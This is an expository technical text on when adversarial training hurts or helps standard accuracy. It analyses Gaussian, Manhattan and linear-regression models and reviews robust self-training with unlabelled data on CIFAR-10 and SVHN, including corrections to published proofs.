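In the staircase problem, more labelled data narrows the gap in standard error and eventually reverses it, but this need not happen in other problems. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that extra data can widen the gap. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) argued that extra data can even make the adversarially trained model itself worse. In both papers, the outcome depends on the size of the perturbations relative to the distance between the classes. Both results are consistent with the staircase result, mostly because the perturbations in the two papers' problems can change the correct answer.

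### A classifier that compares averages with ε

Both papers study two Gaussian clouds. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and feature $j$ is normally distributed with mean $y\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, independently of the other features. The classifier predicts the sign of $w^{\mathsf T}x$. Training minimises the linear loss $-y\,w^{\mathsf T}x$. This loss has no lower bound, so each weight has to stay between $-W$ and $W$. The adversary may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$.

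The linear loss lets us solve for each weight separately. Let $u_j$ be the average of $y\,x_j$ over the training examples, which estimates $\mu_j$. Standard training maximises $u_jw_j$, so it picks $W$ if $u_j$ is positive and $-W$ if it is negative. The worst perturbation lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_j|$ per feature, so adversarial training maximises

$$u_jw_j-\varepsilon|w_j|.$$

If $|u_j|>\varepsilon$, the best weight is the same as in standard training. If $|u_j|<\varepsilon$, every non-zero weight makes the expression negative, so the best weight is zero. Adversarial training thus ignores any feature whose average over the sample is smaller than the perturbation.

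### A gap that widens before it narrows

Take a single feature with $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $W=1$, the values that Chen and colleagues use for their illustration, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. The sample average $u$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation $2/\sqrt n$. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $a=\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma$. The expected test losses on unaltered inputs are

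$$L_{\text{standard}}=-\mu\big[2\Phi(a)-1\big],\qquad L_{\text{adversarial}}=-\mu\big[\Phi(a(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\mu}))+\Phi(a(1+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\mu}))-1\big].$$

With one feature, these losses translate into accuracy. A classifier with the correct sign is right 69.1% of the time, one with the wrong sign is right 30.9% of the time, and one with zero weight does no better than chance.

| Training examples | Standard training, test loss | Adversarial training, test loss | Difference | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
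|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.383 | −0.372 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.683 | −0.625 | 0.058 | 1.1 |
| 9 | −0.866 | −0.761 | 0.105 | 2.0 |
| 14 | −0.939 | −0.823 | 0.116 | 2.2 |
| 36 | −0.997 | −0.933 | 0.064 | 1.2 |
| 100 | −1.000 | −0.994 | 0.006 | 0.1 |

Both test losses fall with each added example, but the gap between them grows until $n=14$ and then shrinks, because the two methods improve at different speeds. Standard training needs enough data to establish that the mean is above 0, while adversarial training needs enough to establish that it is above 0.5. The second margin is half as wide, so the same confidence takes four times as many examples. In general, the factor is $1/(1-\varepsilon/\mu)^2$, which reaches 100 at $\varepsilon=0.9$. With almost no data, both classifiers are close to guessing, so the gap is small. It grows while standard training improves faster, then shrinks as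 standard training nears its lowest loss and adversarial training continues to improve.

Chen and colleagues prove this pattern for any number of features, provided that $\varepsilon$ is smaller than every non-zero $\mu_j$. If all features have the same mean and variance, the gap widens at least as long as

$$n<\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2,$$

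and it narrows once $n$ exceeds a similar expression with an unspecified constant. In the example, the formula guarantees widening only up to six examples, so it is conservative. The factor $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ matters most. A feature as faint as the weak ones in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, with a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 1, would have its largest gap at about 2,200 examples if $\varepsilon$ were 0.02. Anyone who measured the gap only at smaller sample sizes would see it grow and might wrongly conclude that data cannot close it.

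If $\varepsilon$ is larger than every $\mu_j$, the gap keeps widening as the sample size grows and approaches a positive limit. More data makes it clearer that no feature is strong enough to keep, so adversarial training drives all the weights to zero.

The perturbations in this problem can change the most likely label. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$, an input of 0.4 has a 55% probability of belonging to the positive class, and shifting it by 0.5 to $-0.1$ lowers that probability to 49%. Even so, the two training objectives have the same minimiser in the infinite-data limit as long as $\varepsilon<\mu$, much as they do for the round Gaussian clouds that Mehrabi and colleagues studied. In that range, the gap comes only from the finite sample and eventually closes as the sample grows, which agrees with the staircase. Above $\mu$, the two objectives conflict, so the gap remains even with infinite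 data.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a version in which feature $j$ takes only the values $\pm\theta_j$ and matches the label with probability $(1+\tau)/2$. The gap now zigzags with $n$ around a curve with the same rise and fall, and the dividing line is $\varepsilon=\tau\theta$. Rounding each feature to the nearer of its two values undoes any perturbation smaller than $\theta$, so such a perturbation cannot change the label. The gap can still persist however large $n$ grows when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\tau\theta$ and $\theta$ because, as in Nakkiran's example, the hypothesis class contains only linear classifiers, which cannot do this rounding.

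The paper's closing claim that the trade-off is "provably unavoidable for existing adversarial training frameworks" goes well beyond the theorems. In these two classification problems, adversarial training can never have lower standard error than standard training, because it either agrees with standard training or discards a feature that is more likely to help than to harm. But on the staircase, robust training has the lower standard error once the sample is large.

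### Three regimes of perturbation size

Min and colleagues study the same Gaussian problem but follow the adversarially trained model's own test loss instead of the gap. They describe three regimes:

- For weak perturbations, with $\varepsilon$ below some fraction of the smallest $\mu_j$, the test loss falls with every additional example.
- For medium perturbations, with $\varepsilon$ just below $\mu$, the loss follows a double-descent curve. It falls, rises over a range of sample sizes, and then falls again. The range in which it rises becomes arbitrarily long as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$.
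- For strong perturbations, with $\varepsilon$ at or above the largest $\mu_j$, the loss rises with every additional example once $n$ is large enough.

Min and colleagues explain the medium regime by two opposing effects of adding data. The training loss gets closer to the expected loss, but the adversary also has more examples to corrupt, and for a while the harm can outweigh the benefit.

However, the theorem for the medium regime relies on a mistake. Its proof uses Chen and colleagues' formula for the adversarially trained weight, $W\,\text{sign}(u-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(u))$, which is correct when $|u|>\varepsilon$. When $|u|<\varepsilon$, the formula gives $-W\,\text{sign}(u)$, which maximises the worst-case training loss. The weight that minimises it is zero. The table compares the test losses for $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$.

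| Training examples | Test loss by the published formula | Test loss of the actual minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.315 | −0.349 |
| 4 | −0.340 | −0.511 |
| 16 | −0.204 | −0.579 |
| 100 | −0.383 | −0.691 |
| 400 | −0.683 | −0.841 |

The published formula produces the double descent, but the loss of the actual minimiser falls throughout. That loss also falls throughout for every $\varepsilon$ below the smallest $\mu_j$, so the medium regime disappears with this loss function. Chen and colleagues' theorem still holds, because the mistake only doubles the size of the gap and leaves its rise and fall unchanged. The losses in the earlier table come from the actual minimiser.

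The strong regime also persists in a milder form. With $\varepsilon=1.5$ in the same problem, the test loss improves from $-0.30$ with one example to $-0.32$ with two, then worsens to $-0.16$ with 16 and to almost zero with 100. A small sample can have an average above 1.5 by chance, in which case adversarial training keeps the feature and usually gives it the right sign. In a large sample the average is reliably near 1, so training discards the only useful feature. Under the published formula, the loss would keep rising to $+1$, where the classifier is wrong more often than right.

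Double descent does appear in simulations that don't depend on the formula. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that consists of a single threshold, using the 0–1 loss with $\mu=\sigma=1$. For $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, the test error fell with more data after the first three examples. For $\varepsilon$ above 1, it rose. Between 0.7 and 1.0 it rose and then fell, probably because the worst-case error hardly depends on the threshold in this range. At $\varepsilon=0.9$, the best threshold, zero, has a robust error of 46%, compared with 50% for a classifier that gives every input the same label. This difference is too small to detect reliably with a few dozen points, so training may choose a threshold far from zero, and a larger sample is needed to bring it closer to zero.

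A similar change from falling to rising test loss occurred in support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that penalise points on the wrong side of a margin. The loss rose with more data even at $\varepsilon=0.7$, although each feature had a class mean of 1. This loss was the margin penalty rather than a measure of accuracy. The two features were equally informative, so by symmetry the adversarially trained classifier approaches the best possible direction as $n$ grows, provided that $\varepsilon<1$. Its smaller weights raise the margin penalty on unaltered inputs but don't cause more mistakes in the limit.

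To prove a result for the 0–1 loss, Min and colleagues constructed what they call the Manhattan model. There are $N$ locations along a horizontal axis, each with a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$. The classifier is a step function, and everything above it counts as positive. Among equally good step functions, training picks the one closest to the axis. Where there is no training data the function stays at height zero, which is correct for both points. If a positive example appears at some location and $\varepsilon>2\mu$, training has to lower the function to $\mu-\varepsilon$ to keep the perturbed example above it. That is below the negative point, which the classifier now gets wrong. Each newly visited location costs one of its two points, so the expected error is

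$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)^n\Big].$$

With ten locations, the error is 5% after one example, 33% after ten and close to 50% after a hundred. The published proof leaves out the factor of ½, but the error increases with sample size either way. When $\varepsilon<2\mu$, the error is zero at every sample size.

As on the staircase, the learner's default is correct and fitting the perturbation sets makes it worse. On the staircase, though, each new example gives the learner correct information about a whole stair. Here, a perturbation larger than $2\mu$ can carry a positive point past the negative point at the same location. No classifier can label both points correctly under such an attack, so more data only teaches the classifier to get one of them wrong in more places.

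Min and colleagues concede in the 2021 version of their paper that perturbations in practice are usually smaller than the signal, and that they included the strong regime mainly for completeness. Their claim about perturbation size is reasonable for the strongest features in a photograph. But a perturbation too small to hide an object can still exceed the class means of many faint features, as it does in Tsipras and colleagues' example.

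### Examples per dimension in linear regression

In noisy regression, adversarial training can outperform standard training on small samples but lose that advantage on large ones. Chen and colleagues give an extreme case with one input $x$, a true slope of 1 and standard normal noise. If $x$ is also standard normal and the training set has a single example, standard training estimates the slope as $y/x$, which can be enormous when $x$ is near zero, and its expected squared error is infinite. Adversarial training penalises large slopes and has a finite expected error, so the gap, adversarial error minus standard error, starts at minus infinity. The gap then grew with more data for every $\varepsilon$ they tried, down to 0.05.

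When $x$ was instead one plus a Poisson variable with mean 5, the gap shrank with more data for $\varepsilon$ up to 6 and grew for $\varepsilon$ of 7 or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the spacing of the inputs matters, since distinct Poisson values are at least one apart while normally distributed values lie closer together. A simpler explanation for the high threshold is that the Poisson inputs are about six times as large. For a slope $w$, the worst-case loss is $(|y-wx|+\varepsilon|w|)^2$. With unlimited data, its minimum is at $w=0$ once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\mathbb E[xy]/\mathbb E|y|$. This ratio is about 0.89 for the normal inputs and about 6.8 for the Poisson ones, which is between 6 and 7, where the behaviour changed.

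Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, treat the general problem. The $p$ inputs are independent standard normal variables, the answer is $x^{\mathsf T}\theta_0$ plus noise, and the adversary may move each input vector a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$. They let the number of examples $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\delta=n/p$. The adversary's best move is always along $\theta$, so the training objective becomes

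$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-x_i^{\mathsf T}\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

The term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ pulls the parameters towards zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) relates adversarial training to parameter-shrinkage methods and minimum-norm interpolation. The exact errors depend on random data in a complicated way, but Javanmard and colleagues reduce the problem to an optimisation over five numbers. Its solution gives the limiting standard and robust errors, which closely match simulations with $p=1{,}000$.

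When there are fewer examples than parameters ($\delta<1$), a small or moderate $\varepsilon$ lowers the standard error, most steeply as $\delta$ approaches 1. The improvement is weaker when $\delta$ is somewhat above 1. At $\delta=10$, the standard error is almost flat near $\varepsilon=0$ and then rises quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows.

Noise explains this order. Suppose the noise and the true function each contribute variance 1 to the answers. For $\delta>1$, ordinary least squares has a standard error of $1+1/(\delta-1)$. At $\delta=1.5$ this equals 3, which is worse than the error of 2 from always predicting zero, so shrinking the parameters can reduce the error a great deal. At $\delta=10$ the error is 1.11, and shrinking can reduce it only slightly. Shrinkage still moves the parameters away from their true values, and with plentiful data this adds more error than shrinkage removes.

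The loss of standard accuracy does not vanish in the infinite-data limit. Javanmard and colleagues prove that, as $\delta$ grows, adversarial training with an appropriate $\varepsilon$ reaches the best achievable combinations of standard and robust error. But the two errors conflict, as in Mehrabi and colleagues' linear regression, because the adversary can change the correct answer. The staircase problem shows the opposite dependence on sample size without contradicting this result, because its perturbations preserve the correct answer. The closest counterpart is the staircase with zero slope, where robust training also helped most on small samples by suppressing noise.

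Javanmard and colleagues also find double descent in adversarial training. In ordinary linear regression, test error peaks when the model can only just fit the data. The same peak appears in adversarial training, and a larger $\varepsilon$ moves it to fewer examples per parameter.

They note that Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which adversarial training raised networks' standard accuracy when there were few training examples and lowered it when there were many.

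### How many examples robustness itself needs

All these papers compare two training methods by their standard error. How many examples a low robust error requires is the separate question that Schmidt and colleagues answered with an order of $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, for a problem where one example is enough for high standard accuracy. (Chen and colleagues cite the requirement as order $d$, which overstates it.)

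For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a class mean of $+1$ or $-1$ and a standard deviation of 5, and the classifier's weights are the average of the training examples multiplied by their labels. With one training example, each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up all the features. The score averages 10,000 in favor of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time.

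An adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 does not have to let the noise cancel. The attack moves every feature against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, to which noise contributes as much as signal does. With one example this sum is about 40,700, so the attack takes away some 20,300 points and the classifier is almost always wrong. Averaging over more examples removes the noise from the weights:

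| Training examples | Average score without attack | Score lost to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | about 0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | about 57% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | almost 100% |

Perturbations of this size can change the most likely label only for the very rare inputs near the boundary between the clouds, so a nearly perfect robust classifier exists. Every row uses the same training method, and more data improves both standard and robust accuracy.

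### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy too

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training on a small sample can lower both standard and robust accuracy. In their example, the first of $d$ features equals $+r/2$ or $-r/2$, depending on the label. The others are pure noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The adversary may change only the first feature, and by less than $r/2$, so the sign of that feature always determines the label.

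This problem satisfies the same conditions as the staircase. The perturbations do not change the true labels, the labels contain no noise, and the linear classifier that uses only the first feature has perfect standard and robust accuracy. The learning algorithm returns the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this classifier when the data are separable.

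With fewer examples than noise features, the noise alone is enough to separate the training set. Let $\gamma$ be the widest margin that the noise features can achieve by themselves. The best combination puts weight on the signal and on this noise direction in the proportion

$$\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon\Big):\gamma,$$

where $\varepsilon=0$ for standard training. Adversarial training moves every example towards the true boundary, which makes the first feature look weaker than it is. The classifier compensates by relying more on noise that happens to fit the training set and is useless on new inputs.

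In one of their simulated settings there are 1,000 features and 50 examples, with $r=12$. If $\sigma=1$, then $\gamma$ is typically about 4.4. For $\varepsilon=4.5$, standard training weights signal to noise as 6 to 4.4 and adversarial training as 1.5 to 4.4. On new inputs this gives roughly the following errors:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | almost 0% | 2% |
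| Robust error at $\varepsilon=4.5$ | 2% | 30% |

Clarysse and colleagues prove that, for any sample smaller than the number of noise features, the robust error rises steadily with the perturbation size used in training. It is therefore best to train with no perturbation, whatever attack the classifier will face, contrary to the usual advice to train on the attack one expects. The harm from adversarial training grows with the number of features per example until standard training also fails to find the signal, and then the difference between the two methods shrinks.

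The proof covers directed attacks, which concentrate on the signal, and extends to attacks with a limited total change over all features. The image experiments likewise use visible alterations that hide part of the object. In one experiment, a network pretrained on a large image collection classifies photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and the adversary may darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. Under motion blur, adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. Small black masks on subsets of CIFAR-10 produced the same reversal.

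To find out why, Clarysse and colleagues used the fact that the robust error is at most the standard error plus the share of inputs on which the attack changes the prediction. With 20 bird photographs, adversarial training slightly reduced the share of predictions that the attack could change, but it raised the standard error by more. Stopping training early did not remove the effect. In the mask experiments, searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training raised the robust error, as the theory predicts, because a better attack hides more of the signal.

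The mechanism resembles the one in the staircase problem, where robust training also failed to raise robust accuracy when the missing upper stairs were common enough. In both problems, the perturbations are harmless to a learner that already knows the true function, but fitting them on a small sample pushes the learner towards a function that is wrong where it has no data. However, adversarial training does raise robust accuracy against the usual attacks on image classifiers, which spread invisible changes over all the pixels, as it did on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

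## Closing the gap with unlabelled data

On the staircase, the standard fit is a straight line that is nearly right even on stairs missing from the training set, while the robust fit levels off there. The line can therefore be used to label additional unlabelled inputs, which are added to the original data for robust training. The robust fit then has to rise with the line from stair to stair while staying level within each perturbation set.

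Researchers call this method robust self-training. Two 2019 papers independently proposed it as a way to raise robust accuracy: *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues). Carmon and colleagues credit two other teams with related work around the same time. Najafi and colleagues replaced the generated labels with soft labels weighted by an adversarial loss, and Zhai and colleagues trained a model at every step on its own current predictions.

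Two observations motivated the idea. First, a predictor is robust if its output is stable around natural inputs, and checking stability requires no labels. Second, a standardly trained network is accurate on unaltered images, so most of the labels it generates are correct. Raghunathan and colleagues then asked whether the method also recovers the standard accuracy that adversarial training loses.

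### The algorithm and its four losses

Robust self-training has three steps:

1. Train a standard model, $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$, on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs. These generated labels are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model robustly on both sets of data.

The first step uses standard training because the first model only has to label unaltered inputs, on which it makes fewer mistakes than an adversarially trained model.

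The last step minimises a weighted sum of four average losses:

$$\alpha\,\hat L_{\text{std-lab}}(\theta)+\beta\,\hat L_{\text{rob-lab}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\hat L_{\text{std-unlab}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\hat L_{\text{rob-unlab}}(\theta).$$

| Loss | Compares the prediction at | With | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat L_{\text{std-lab}}$ | each labelled input | its true label | fit the known answers |
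| $\hat L_{\text{rob-lab}}$ | the worst perturbation of each labelled input | its true label | keep predictions stable around labelled inputs |
| $\hat L_{\text{std-unlab}}$ | each unlabelled input | its generated label | stay close to the standard model |
| $\hat L_{\text{rob-unlab}}$ | the worst perturbation of each unlabelled input | its generated label | keep predictions stable around unlabelled inputs |

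In their CIFAR-10 experiments with ordinary adversarial training and all 50,000 labels, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the two loss terms for labelled images a weight of 0.05 each and the two for unlabelled images 0.45 each. With 5,000 labels, they reversed these weights, because a standard model trained on fewer labels assigns less accurate labels to the unlabelled images.

### A guarantee for linear regression

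Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper applies to the setting in which extra points with correct labels could raise the standard error: linear regression without noise, where $y=x^{\mathsf T}\theta^\star$ and perturbations preserve the label. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training satisfies

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})\le L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})=L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}).$$

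It never has a higher standard error than the standard fit, and an adversary cannot increase its error at all.

In this setting the true parameter fits every label exactly and makes the same prediction throughout every perturbation set. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore turn three of the four losses into strict requirements. The new fit must reproduce the true labels, and its prediction must stay constant on the perturbation sets of both labelled and unlabelled inputs. The generated labels may be wrong, so the fit only has to come as close to them as these requirements allow:

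$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[(x^{\mathsf T}\theta-x^{\mathsf T}\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^2\big]=\arg\min_\theta\;(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}).$$

The average squared difference between two linear predictors depends only on the predictors and $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}]$, so unlabelled inputs are enough to compute it. Robust self-training measures distance with $\Sigma$, which avoids the mismatch between norm and inputs that made the minimum-norm interpolant less accurate.

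The published proof takes a page of algebra, but there is a shorter argument. The parameters that meet the requirements form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and $\theta^\star$ belongs to it. The robust self-training fit is the point of this set closest to $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$, with distance measured by $\Sigma$. The step from $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ to the closest point is perpendicular to the set, in the sense that goes with this distance, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

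$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})=L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})+(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}).$$

The last term is never negative, which proves the inequality. It is also exactly the amount by which the standard error falls, and it grows with how much the standard fit's predictions have to change to become invariant. The invariant fit's standard and robust errors are equal because neither it nor the true function changes within a perturbation set.

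In the three-parameter example, $\theta^\star=(1,0,1)$ and the inputs have ten times as much variance along the second axis as along the first. The requirements are $\theta_3=1$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$. The standard fit is $(0,0,1)$, which violates the second. Moving it to a point $(\theta_1,\theta_2,1)$ that meets both requirements changes its predictions by a mean squared amount of $\theta_1^2+10\,\theta_2^2$, which is smallest at $\theta_1=\tfrac{10}{11}$ and $\theta_2=\tfrac1{11}$.

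| Method | Fitted parameters | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | about 3.6 |
| Robust training | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The correction removes $\tfrac{10}{11}$ of the standard fit's error of 1, leaving $\tfrac1{11}$. Robust self-training puts most of the missing weight on the first axis, where a change affects predictions least.

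Every perturbation of every possible input gives an equation to check for invariance, but in $d$ dimensions at most $d$ of these equations are independent, even if there are infinitely many. Raghunathan and colleagues find an independent set with a procedure that resembles adversarial training. Each round finds a perturbation that changes the current prediction, adds an equation that rules out the change, and refits. The procedure stops when no such perturbation is left. In the example, one equation is enough.

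The theorem holds no matter which exact fit of the labelled data generates the new labels, so a better standard learner gives a stronger guarantee. But the theorem compares robust self-training only with that standard fit. Plain robust training can still have a lower standard error than robust self-training, as it does in the example if the two variances are swapped.

### When the assumptions fail

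The guarantee needs labels without noise, because the true parameter may not fit noisy labels and so may not meet the requirements. In the example, robust self-training still helps when the noise is small. If the single training label is $1+e$ instead of 1, robust self-training has a standard error of $(1+10e^2)/11$, compared with 1 for the standard fit, leaving out an error in the third weight that both fits share. Robust self-training therefore has the lower error as long as the noise $e$ is smaller in size than the true label of 1.

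The example doesn't need unlimited unlabelled inputs, but the inputs do have to come from roughly the right distribution. The table shows what happens when the variances of the unlabelled inputs differ from those of the test inputs, with the two coordinates still uncorrelated.

| Variances of the unlabelled inputs | First two fitted weights | Standard error on test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 (correct) | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.09 |
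| 1 and 5 | (0.83, 0.17) | 0.31 |
| 1 and 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 2.75 |
| 10 and 1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 9.1 |

Robust self-training beats the standard fit when the second variance is more than about 2.3 times the first. With equal variances, the unlabelled inputs don't help, and the result is the same as for robust training. If the unlabelled inputs vary mostly along the wrong axis, the error is nine times that of the standard fit.

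Finally, perturbations must preserve the label. If they change the correct answer, the true function is not invariant to them, and forcing the model to be invariant on more inputs teaches it the same error on those inputs. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy even with unlimited labelled data, so adding unlabelled data cannot restore it.

### The staircase with 1,000 unlabelled points

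In their 2019 simulations, Raghunathan and colleagues added 1,000 unlabelled inputs to the staircase problem. Robust self-training then had about the same standard error as standard training on the same labels, which removed most of the gap. Its robust error was lower than that of either standard or robust training.

The ten-stair worked example shows why so few points suffice. A thousand unlabelled inputs almost certainly include every stair, and the line gives every anchor its correct label. About ten of the inputs are shifted from their anchors and get slightly wrong labels, such as 7.3 instead of 7. A fit that has to stay level on a stair takes the average of the labels there, so one wrong label among ten moves it by only 0.03. With a very weak penalty, the standard and robust errors are both roughly 0.00001, compared with 0.55 for robust training without the unlabelled points.

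This works because the line is accurate where there are no labels. On the staircase without a slope, noisy labels can tilt the line. Robust self-training would then copy the tilt and lose the advantage that robust training had.

### CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images

The unlabelled photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection assembled from web searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the collection's pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh category for everything else. They used its scores to choose 50,000 images per CIFAR-10 category and excluded any that were close to a test image.

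Raghunathan and colleagues used the same 500,000 images for the following comparison, with perturbations of size $\varepsilon=8/255$. The results are from 2019 and 2020, and later methods have done better.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
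| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

The unlabelled images raised standard accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points for adversarial training, and by 5.7 and 7.7 points respectively for TRADES. The 84.0% standard accuracy for TRADES is probably a mistake, since Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues both report 84.9%, which would make the gain 4.8 points. The 63.1% robust accuracy is slightly too high, because an attack that Carmon and colleagues tuned against their network lowered it to 62.5%.

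Unlabelled data also improves robustness that is guaranteed against any attack of a given size, so the gain does not depend on which attacks are used for testing. Carmon and colleagues trained networks whose robustness they could certify by adding random noise to each input many times and taking the most frequent answer. Adding unlabelled images to the training data raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer at $\varepsilon=2/255$ from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

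The table's rows for standard self-training and robust consistency training show which losses matter. Standard self-training uses the generated labels only on unaltered images, and the network has almost no robustness. Robust consistency training uses no generated labels and only penalises predictions that change under perturbation. Compared with TRADES, it gained about one point of robust accuracy but lost some standard accuracy. This fits the linear theory, in which the loss that holds the new fit to the standard one protects standard accuracy.

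Training on more varied copies of the labelled images did not help the way new images did. Carmon and colleagues tried two strong forms of data augmentation, one that hides patches of an image and one that applies combinations of edits. Both improve the standard accuracy of ordinary networks, but neither improved the robustly trained ones.

A substantial accuracy gap remained. Standard self-training, which used the same extra images, reached 96.4%. Comparing models trained on the same data, the gap for adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the gap for TRADES shrank from 11.2 points (10.3 with the corrected figure) to 6.7. Theorem 2 makes a weaker comparison, with a standard model that has no extra images, but the networks fell short of that too. Adversarial training with the extra images reached 91.8%, which is 3.4 points below that standard model's 95.2%. This does not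 contradict the theorem, because its assumptions do not hold for networks, but it means the theorem alone cannot explain the results on photographs.

In 2019 Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that unlabelled data was sufficient to "mitigate" the trade-off. A year later they said that whether enough unlabelled data could eliminate it was an open question. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) still describes the trade-off as persistent, and says that unlabelled data improves the combinations of standard and robust accuracy that a network can reach.

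### Smaller perturbations and fewer labels

Robust self-training did outperform standard training when the perturbations were smaller. In that experiment, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and averaged the results of two runs.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, $\varepsilon=1/255$ | 94.6% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
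| Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon=1/255$ | near 0% | 85.6% | 88.7% |
| Standard accuracy, $\varepsilon=2/255$ | 94.6% | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon=2/255$ | near 0% | 77.9% | 83.5% |

This agrees with the theorem, but the comparison favours robust self-training, since the standard network was trained without the 500,000 extra images. Those images raised the accuracy of standard training by 1.2 points in the larger network. If they helped the smaller network as much, standard self-training would reach about 95.8%, slightly above both figures for robust self-training. The accuracy gap would then be about 0.2 points at $\varepsilon=1/255$ and 0.7 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, compared with 0.5 and 1.9 points without unlabelled images.

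Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the experiment with random subsets of the labelled images, down to a tenth of them. Robust self-training had a lower standard error than standard training at every size, by up to a fifth on the smaller subsets. Its advantage over adversarial training was also greatest when labels were scarce: it raised robust accuracy by about 15 points on small subsets and about 5 on large ones, and its improvement in standard error was about three times as large. This pattern would be expected if adversarial training loses accuracy because its sample is too small, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because extra images help most training methods more when the original sample is small.

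### How much wrong labels matter

Carmon and colleagues measured how much worse generated labels are than true ones on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that comes with 531,000 additional labelled images. At $\varepsilon=4/255$, they trained one network on these images with generated labels replacing the true ones, and another with the true labels.

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
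|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 with generated labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

True labels raised standard and robust accuracy by only 0.4 points each, so nearly all the benefit came from the images. House numbers are an easy case, though, because a standard network makes few mistakes on them.

To test the effect of worse labels, Uesato and colleagues trained labelling networks on 500 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Each network labelled 16,000 images for adversarial training, which also used 4,000 images with true labels. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the labelling error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at a 48% error rate, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used only the 4,000 labelled images.

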